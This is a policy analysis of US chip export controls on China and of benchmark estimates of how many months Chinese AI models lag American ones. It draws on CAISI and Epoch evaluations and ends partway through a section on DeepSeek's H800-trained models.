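# Chinese frontier AI models under chip restrictions: what they show about excluding China from an AI coalition

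## How denying chips is meant to keep a state from the AI frontier

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require companies to get a government licence before selling certain processors, or the machines that make them, to buyers in another country. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands have brought their own controls on chipmaking equipment closer to the American ones. Chinese companies have nevertheless kept releasing advanced AI models, some months behind the best American ones. Their record matters for AI governance more widely because several proposals for international control of AI depend on the few states that produce the chips withholding them from states outside the group.

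The frontier is the capability level of the best AI models that developers have released by a given date. A supplier club is a group of states that together control advanced chips, chipmaking tools or cloud access and agree to deny them to one or more excluded states. The United States and its partners already form a loose supplier club, with China as the excluded state.

### Why a few states can withhold the chips

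An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs through text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model, for users or for research. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do well because they carry out thousands of small calculations at the same time. Engineers measure compute, the computing power used for training or inference, in single operations (FLOP) or in chips of a stated type. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. One chip running continuously at a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than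 600 years to do that. Developers therefore link many thousands of chips together, and the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of the chips.

Few companies can supply what such chips require. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan. The factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) type that prints the finest patterns. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it busy, comes mainly from South Korean companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the United States and a small number of democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to them. Belfield contrasts this with nuclear trade, where each dual-use good on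 the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Blocking a single step can therefore have a large effect. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Dutch block on EUV exports should in principle prevent Chinese production of chips at the two- and three-nanometre level.

China is one of two countries that together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The controls therefore apply to a state that already has chips, engineers and money.

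### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

The first rule came in October 2022 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. It applied to chips from foreign factories too, because Washington claims authority over goods that anyone makes with American technology, software or tools. To separate forbidden chips from permitted ones, BIS set a performance threshold: a technical figure at or above which a chip needs a licence. As Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, summarise the rule, a chip fell under it only if it met two conditions together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its total processing performance (TPP) had to reach 4,800. The formula is

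TPP = 2 × MAC × b

where MAC is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions (each step counts as two operations), and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, exactly on the line.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions for requiring an export licence. The company responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips with the link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. These no longer met the link-speed condition, so they needed no licence. Any threshold can be avoided this way, because regulators have to publish it so that exporters can comply, and chip designers can then build to just below it. Regulators can change the threshold later, but that doesn't recover the chips already exported.

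BIS moved the threshold in October 2023. Reducing link speed no longer exempted a chip from control. Under the criteria as of January 2025, a chip is controlled if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The density test stops makers from selling several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia again stayed below the threshold with the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, so it suits inference better than training.

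On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration tightened controls on the inputs to chipmaking. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how it restricted HBM exports to all of China and banned more chipmaking tools. It also added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to its trade blacklist. The AI Diffusion Rule, which followed in January 2025, is the closest Washington has come to drafting a formal supplier club. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes its three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could trade chips freely, most other countries would get licences within a cap on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS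 formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

After that the policy swung back and forth. In the spring of 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20, and in the summer it granted licences on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. Like the H100 and H20, the H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two measures put the decision into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A 25 per cent tariff of 14 January 2026 collects the government's share as the chips pass through the United States for testing, and a BIS rule of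 15 January replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that this holds for any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disputed whether the earlier rules had ever left a gap for such buyers.

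### China's own limits on Nvidia chips

From mid-2025 Beijing also restricted the chip trade. In July 2025, as Washington cleared the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip, and in September it effectively blacklisted another Nvidia product designed for the Chinese market. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of the H200 for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to The Information, as cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Analysts cited in the South China Morning Post article *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary measure to ease a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the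 goal. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips apiece, still had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November, about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, two unnamed people told Reuters. One Reuters source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, and that its interim chief executive gave no reason.

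Chinese demand remained strong. At the end of October, sellers on the mainland asked more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, though this figure too comes from a single unnamed person. If it is roughly right, Chinese developers were short of chips that the US government was willing to let them have. For 2026 at least, the Chinese government is responsible for some of the shortage, which makes it harder to infer the effect of American denial from how far Chinese models lag.

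### Belfield's case for a supplier club

Belfield's proposal, dated September 2024, would turn the chip controls into a lasting institution. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that had not shown that it complied with common rules on safe and secure AI development. A new international agency would shape those rules and help to monitor compliance. Members would enforce the agreement in stages, starting with a registry that identified each chip. At a minimum, reports from six companies could be enough for this first stage. Members would then add custody records and random audits, followed by security features inside the chips, such as location checks. They would use the system to withhold chips from every state that stayed out of the agency only in the last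 stage.

A second institution, a US-led public-private partnership of allies, would train frontier models itself. Its members would include countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. They would share the cost of computing clusters, which may run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The partnership would exclude China, and Belfield calls a joint US-Chinese effort neither feasible nor desirable. The Secure Chips Agreement is more open in principle, since a state that came into compliance could buy chips again, an option the present controls don't offer. But Belfield thinks the agency behind the agreement would more likely consist of US allies without China.

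Supporters of such a club argue that frontier models need ever more compute, and that a small group can control it because it comes from a handful of friendly states. They say these states have reasons to stay united: they fear unsafe AI built elsewhere, do not want a "compute haven" to undercut their rules, and want to keep their own access to chips. The resulting lead over any rival, they argue, would relieve the pressure to race and leave time to test systems before deploying them.

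Much of this depends on the premise that state-of-the-art chips are "hard to stockpile". A state that stockpiles enriched uranium still has it decades later. Stockpiled chips also keep working, but Belfield argues that each new generation outclasses them within years or even months, so a company that wants to compete at the frontier must keep buying and soon can no longer compete if its supplier stops selling.

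Hardware trends largely support the idea that a state cut off from new chips will fall behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip bought today would deliver half the performance of the newest one after about 17 months and a quarter after 34. The compute used in frontier training runs grows even faster, because developers also buy more chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a doubling time of about six months. A country that matched the frontier's compute when sales stopped, and then added none, would have one sixteenth of the frontier's compute two years later.

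A stockpile of old chips stays useful for longer where memory bandwidth limits performance, as it often does in inference, because bandwidth has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The premise also holds only if the stockpile stops growing, whether through legal sales, smuggling or domestic production. Belfield concedes that a club creates incentives for smuggling, for algorithms that need less compute and for domestic supply chains, but in 2024 judged the smuggling small and Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away. Belfield also says the case for the scheme would be much weaker if compute stopped driving progress or if algorithms improved enough to replace it.

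### Delay and exclusion

Denying chips can result in delay or exclusion. Delay means that the excluded state reaches each capability level after a bounded lag, which may be long and vary from one model to the next but settles around some value over the years. Exclusion means that the lag keeps growing, or that the state never reaches the level at all. Distinguishing the two requires tracking the lag over time, because a single measurement of, say, eight months is consistent with either.

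A simple model shows what drives the trend. Suppose that frontier compute doubles every *a* years, that the excluded state starts with *k* times less, and that its own compute doubles every *b* years. After *t* years it has the compute that the frontier had *L* years before, where

L = a × log₂(k) + t × (1 − a/b)

If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the second term is zero and the lag stays constant. If compute doubles every six months, for example, a tenfold shortage puts the excluded state about 20 months behind. If the excluded state's compute doubles only once a year while the leader's still doubles every six months, the lag grows by six months each year. If the excluded state's compute stops growing, the lag grows by a full year each year. Even a severe shortage therefore causes only a fixed delay as long as the excluded state's compute grows as fast as the leader's, and keeping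 that state from the frontier requires a lasting difference in growth rates. This calculation covers only compute, and a country that uses its chips better or learns from others' models can lag less in capability than in hardware.

A fixed performance limit pushes towards exclusion, because the best chips keep improving while the chips that can legally be sold to China do not. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that under the rules of January 2025, Nvidia's best chip on the American market, a Blackwell model, had 23.6 times the processing performance of the strongest one it could sell to China. The industry had passed that permitted level in 2020. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times and raised the permitted level to one that the best chips had passed only in 2024. A government that always sold the previous generation would keep the gap roughly constant, deliberately delaying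 China rather than excluding it. These figures compare peak performance per chip, and they assume that the controls work and that nobody else sells comparable chips. Per dollar, the gaps were smaller, at 5.16 times before the H200 decision and 2.57 times after it.

American policy has mostly aimed at delay. The Congressional Research Service describes its purpose as sustaining the US lead and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) also describes an intention to slow China. Belfield's text can be read as supporting either exclusion or delay. In it, companies cut off from new chips become unable to compete at the frontier, which is exclusion, but the allied partnership needs only a clear lead, which a long enough delay would provide. How long the delay must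 be depends on what the partnership wants to do with the time.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps last. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the first industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from rivals in Europe and the United States. The comparison probably overstates the excluded state's chances, since mechanics in many countries could copy a spinning machine, while only one company in the world makes EUV tools. But the excluded state could still make progress even if a chip ban kept it from getting those tools.

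### Ways round the denial

Ansari points out that the controls depend on abilities they don't provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when it passes through a third country, and stopping a restricted company from renting equivalent compute or pooling weaker chips. China has six main ways around the controls.

- Its companies can legally buy reduced chips that fit under the threshold, such as the H800 and later the H20, and link more of them together.
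- They can stockpile before a rule takes effect, and a Chinese antitrust decision of 2020 helps them by obliging Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs.
- Smugglers bring in forbidden chips through intermediaries, at a price: in October 2026 sellers on the mainland asked more than 20 million yuan for a single Blackwell server.
- Chinese firms can use rented overseas compute, meaning chips in a third country that they operate remotely without importing them, a practice that a BIS rule of November 2026 now restricts.
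- Chinese manufacturers can make domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend family, although the controls on tools and memory hamper production.
- Developers can learn from others' models, by studying open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

These routes affect the lag differently. A stockpile raises the excluded state's compute once and then ages. Rented and domestic chips can keep its compute growing, and in the model above, whether compute keeps growing determines whether the state is delayed or excluded. Learning from others' models lowers the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached, but helps a developer much less in going beyond it.

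## How many months Chinese models lag, and how the lag is measured

Published estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ widely. American AI leaders and policymakers relied on estimates of six to twelve months before the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the release, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, drawing on a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The two figures mostly measure different things because they use different tests and compare different models.

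All estimates of the lag start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because benchmark scores don't measure time, evaluators combine the scores of many models into one measure of capability, then find when the leader reached the follower's current level. The time since then is the backward-looking lag. The figures below count only publicly released models unless stated otherwise.

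### CAISI's method

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It belongs to NIST, the standards institute of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions:

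1. It runs the models on the tasks and records which ones each model solves.
2. It assumes that each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the probability of success depends only on the difference between them: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). This is the logistic function. It equals one half when capability matches difficulty, and approaches 0 or 1 as the two move apart.
3. It finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) count equally, as do the benchmarks within each domain.
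4. It plots each model's capability against its release date. For each country it takes the models that beat every earlier one from that country, and fits a straight line through them. The horizontal distance between the American and the Chinese line is the lag.

CAISI publishes the capabilities on a stretched scale, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds of solving a task. (Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.) DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The ratio of their odds is therefore

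10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves once in ten attempts, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the odds ratio between about 11 and 18.

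The ratio applies to a single task. The difference looks smaller over a whole benchmark, because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and V4 scored 46 per cent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about 4.4 times higher.

V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the two national trend lines were also roughly eight months apart. This implies that the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months. At that pace, an error of 50 or 60 points in a Chinese model's score shifts its estimated lag by about a month.

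### Why DeepSeek's tests imply two months

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 performs about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Both had come out only about two months before V4. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the disagreement probably isn't about how to run the model. CAISI's results show where it comes from:

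| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
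| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 matches or slightly outperforms Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek had reported. Including those three lengthens the estimated lag from about two months to about eight.

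One possible reason for the pattern is contamination, meaning that a model may have seen public test questions, or close variants of them, during training. Contamination could hardly raise scores on PortBench or the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, because neither is public. But V4 also did badly on the cyber benchmark, which is public. V4 is probably also weaker at long tasks that require a model to take many actions. The mathematics tests no longer separate the models much, because every large model now scores above 90 per cent on them.

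CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking unflattering ones. The same disagreement came up in June with GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench and matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall. CAISI gives no lag in months, but the release dates imply about six.

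### Doubts about CAISI's figures

Several of CAISI's choices still pushed V4's lag upwards, or at least can't be checked. CAISI weights every domain equally, so V4's poor results in cyber and abstract reasoning, with one benchmark each in the table, count as much as its results in mathematics, with three. CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. It built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test. On the agentic tasks, it set the same cap for all models on how much text they could process, which may hurt those that reason at length. The July results for GLM-5.2 no longer include ARC-AGI-2, so part of the apparent improvement from eight months to six could come from the change in tests.

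CAISI's position is also political. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, covering DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The evaluation itself was more measured. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of the benchmarks and solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks, but CAISI did not convert the difference into months. The department has reasons to favour either a long lag or a short one. A long lag is good advertising for American models and suggests that the controls work, while a short one would be an argument for tightening them.

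In December 2025 CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. Here too, the lag varied by domain, and a single capability score averages over that variation. On one mathematics test K2 Thinking scored 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40 per cent to GPT-5's 73.5, and it was also behind Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

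An outside organisation using a different method got much the same result for the same model, which is the best reason to take CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag seriously.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like CAISI it uses item response theory, but it fits the model's score on each whole benchmark rather than the success or failure on each task. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes how each benchmark gets two parameters, so that

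expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50 per cent, and a is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. Models don't all have to take the same tests. This matters for comparisons over several years, because, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue, every benchmark belongs to a particular era and no single fixed set can measure all models.

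Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores exactly 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores exactly 150. In data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. The two methods share some benchmarks, so they are not fully independent, but Epoch does not answer to the Commerce Secretary.

CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but two other Chinese models released in April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, score slightly higher on the ECI, at about 151, and lag by five to six months. Their margins of error overlap with V4's, so this order could be wrong. V4's lag on these measures was eight months, but China's may have been shorter.

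Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That figure is a rough guide to the Chinese lag, because most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. Epoch also measured the gap between open and closed models as 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier was rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which 8 points would take almost seven months. Even within one index, the estimated lag depends on how analysts match models to one another, because scores rise in jumps as new models are released.

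Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 465* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tests. In a simulated attack on a whole network, which requires many steps in sequence, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4 did worse than one seven months older. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with the Chinese developers, but AISI made the measurements. According to The Decoder, CAISI's cyber series shows both countries' models improving since early 2025, with the Chinese models consistently behind.

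### Why a gap in per cent and a lag in months disagree

Other trackers express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University put it at 2.7 per cent on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of about 3 per cent. China Daily is state-owned and has an interest in reporting that China is catching up.

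A percentage gap compares two countries' scores on the same day, while a lag compares the dates on which they reached the same score. The two measures can diverge for three reasons.

The first is that most benchmarks have a ceiling. V4 is 460 CAISI points behind GPT-5.5. On tasks that V4 solves 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time, a gap of less than three percentage points. On tasks that V4 solves half the time, the gap would be 43 percentage points, though the models and the eight-month lag are the same. As a benchmark gets easier for all models, the percentage gap shrinks even if the follower is still just as many months behind.

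Percentage gaps also depend on where the scale starts. V4 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale (800 against 1260) but 6 per cent below it on the ECI (149.2 against 158.7). Neither scale has a natural zero, so neither percentage means much. Preference leaderboards have the same problem. If the leading model has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means that users prefer the leader in about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. That is a small difference in preference, but users may seldom set tasks on which the stronger model would stand out.

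Finally, the lag in months depends on how fast the frontier advances. According to Epoch, the frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year from September 2024. A 7-point gap is therefore 14 months at the older pace and six at the newer one. Some of the fall in the Chinese lag since 2023 and 2024 may reflect faster American progress rather than a smaller gap between the models.

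### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag uses only past releases. The forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, requires a forecast. If the gap is *g* points, the two are roughly

backward-looking lag = g / (speed at which the leader covered the gap)

forward-looking lag = g / (speed at which the follower will cover it)

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. If the gap is 7 points, and the leader gained 14 points a year but the follower gains 10, the backward-looking lag (the time since the leader had the follower's current score) is six months, and the forward-looking lag (the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current score) is more than eight.

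In July 2026 scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag in two ways. K3, released on 16 July, scored between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) on the ECI, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5, but Epoch's later score of 157.3 is still between those of the same two models. Comparing trend lines fitted to each country's models, which smooth out the jumps between releases, gave a lag of about six months.

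The choice of index mattered more than the choice between these methods. On the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. The ECI seems better for judging whether a state has reached the frontier, though a company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found K3 significantly below the leading American models in cyber capabilities, the area that worries governments most. It does not give the lag in months.

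For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would reach the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in a restricted programme on 7 April 2026. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 converted a figure from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with an uncertainty of roughly nine to 14 months. Moonshot's and Z.ai's individual trends are steeper, and both reach 161 in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the launch. Counted from K3's release in July, the remaining wait was about five to eight months.

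The forward-looking figure is more useful to a supplier club, such as the allied partnership Belfield proposes, because its members would want to know how long they can test a new system before a rival has an equivalent. The backward-looking lag measures that time only if the rival keeps pace.

Neither figure accounts for how many copies of a model a country can run, or how fast they run. A developer short of chips may match a rival's benchmark score and still be unable to serve as many users or run as many research agents. scaling01 gives this as one reason both figures may understate the American lead.

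### Unreleased American models

Release dates are a poor guide to when a capability first existed, because developers use new models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. If a Chinese model reaches the same level on 7 March 2027, as the trend line suggests, that will be 11 months after the launch but more than 12 months after employees got access. Longer safety testing has a similar effect, and scaling01 guesses that it could add a month to the American lead.

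Counting Mythos Preview changes K3's backward-looking lag only slightly. It means American developers had passed K3's level by 24 February at the latest, instead of 5 March, which raises the lower end of the estimate from 4.4 months to 4.7. Earlier unreleased models could add more, but nobody outside the companies knows their scores. Unreleased models have a larger effect on K3's distance from today's frontier, since a company can hold back a model far stronger than anything on sale. In July scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished such models but were delaying them because of legal uncertainty about releases, and that K3 appeared to have caught up only because of this delay. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, which would offset part of the added distance.

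The months that followed make the suspicion plausible. At the start of September, the highest ECI score was still 162.5, from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch's trend line had predicted about 168 for that week, with an upper limit near 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. The top score among released models rose by more than 11 points in five months, about twice its usual speed. Scores change slightly when Epoch refits the index, but far too little to explain this rise.

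### The lag from January 2025 to November 2026

The table uses Epoch's data so that every lag is measured the same way. It includes each Chinese model since January 2025 that raised the country's best ECI score by at least one point, plus DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 because CAISI assessed them. The lower figure for each lag is counted from the first American frontier model that scored higher than the Chinese model, and the upper figure from the last one that scored lower.

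| Release | Chinese model | ECI | Lag at release (months) | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 | |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (update) | 142.0 | 5.3–8.5 | |
| Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 | |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 | CAISI: behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic tasks |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | |
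| Mar 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 | 7.8–9.7 | |
| Apr 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 4.6–6.0 | |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 | CAISI: about 8 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | |
| Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 | CAISI: level with GPT-5.2, so about 6 |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01: about 6 from trend lines |

Up to July 2026, the lag rose and fell with no clear trend. This fits the view that chip controls delay Chinese models better than the view that they keep them from the frontier, since after nearly four years of controls the best Chinese model was still about five months behind on this measure. However, the series is short, and the typical 2-point margin of error in a score is equivalent to almost two months of lag.

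The table also understates China's lag, because it measures the lag on the day each new Chinese model was released. The lag then grows daily until the next release. K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch's data at the start of September. If no Chinese model had beaten it by 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the lag had grown to between eight and nine months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

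The forward-looking lag is longer, at about 11 to 13 months if recent rates of progress hold. K3 is almost 17 points below Fable 5.2. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year from R1 to K3, and scaling01 estimates Moonshot's own pace at nearly 14. At those rates, a Chinese model would reach Fable 5.2's level between the end of September and mid-December 2027. Another jump like the one from Kimi K2.6 to K3, of more than 6 points in three months, would make that happen sooner, and a shortage of chips for the next generation of models could delay it.

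## DeepSeek V3 and R1: trained on reduced chips sold legally

Two models from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek started the public argument over whether the chip controls work. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both are now outdated, and Kimi K3 scores almost 18 points above R1 on Epoch's index. They are still unusually well documented, because DeepSeek published detailed information about its chips, training hours and methods.

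DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology firms.

### How the H800 met the 2022 rule

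V3's training chip was the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, describe two differences. NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, and the chip is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. The arithmetic that matters for training is nearly the same. Their throughput figures imply a peak of about 988 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

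TPP = 988 × 16 ≈ 15,800

This is more than three times the threshold in the October 2022 rule, so the H800 was exempt from the licence requirement only because its links were slower.

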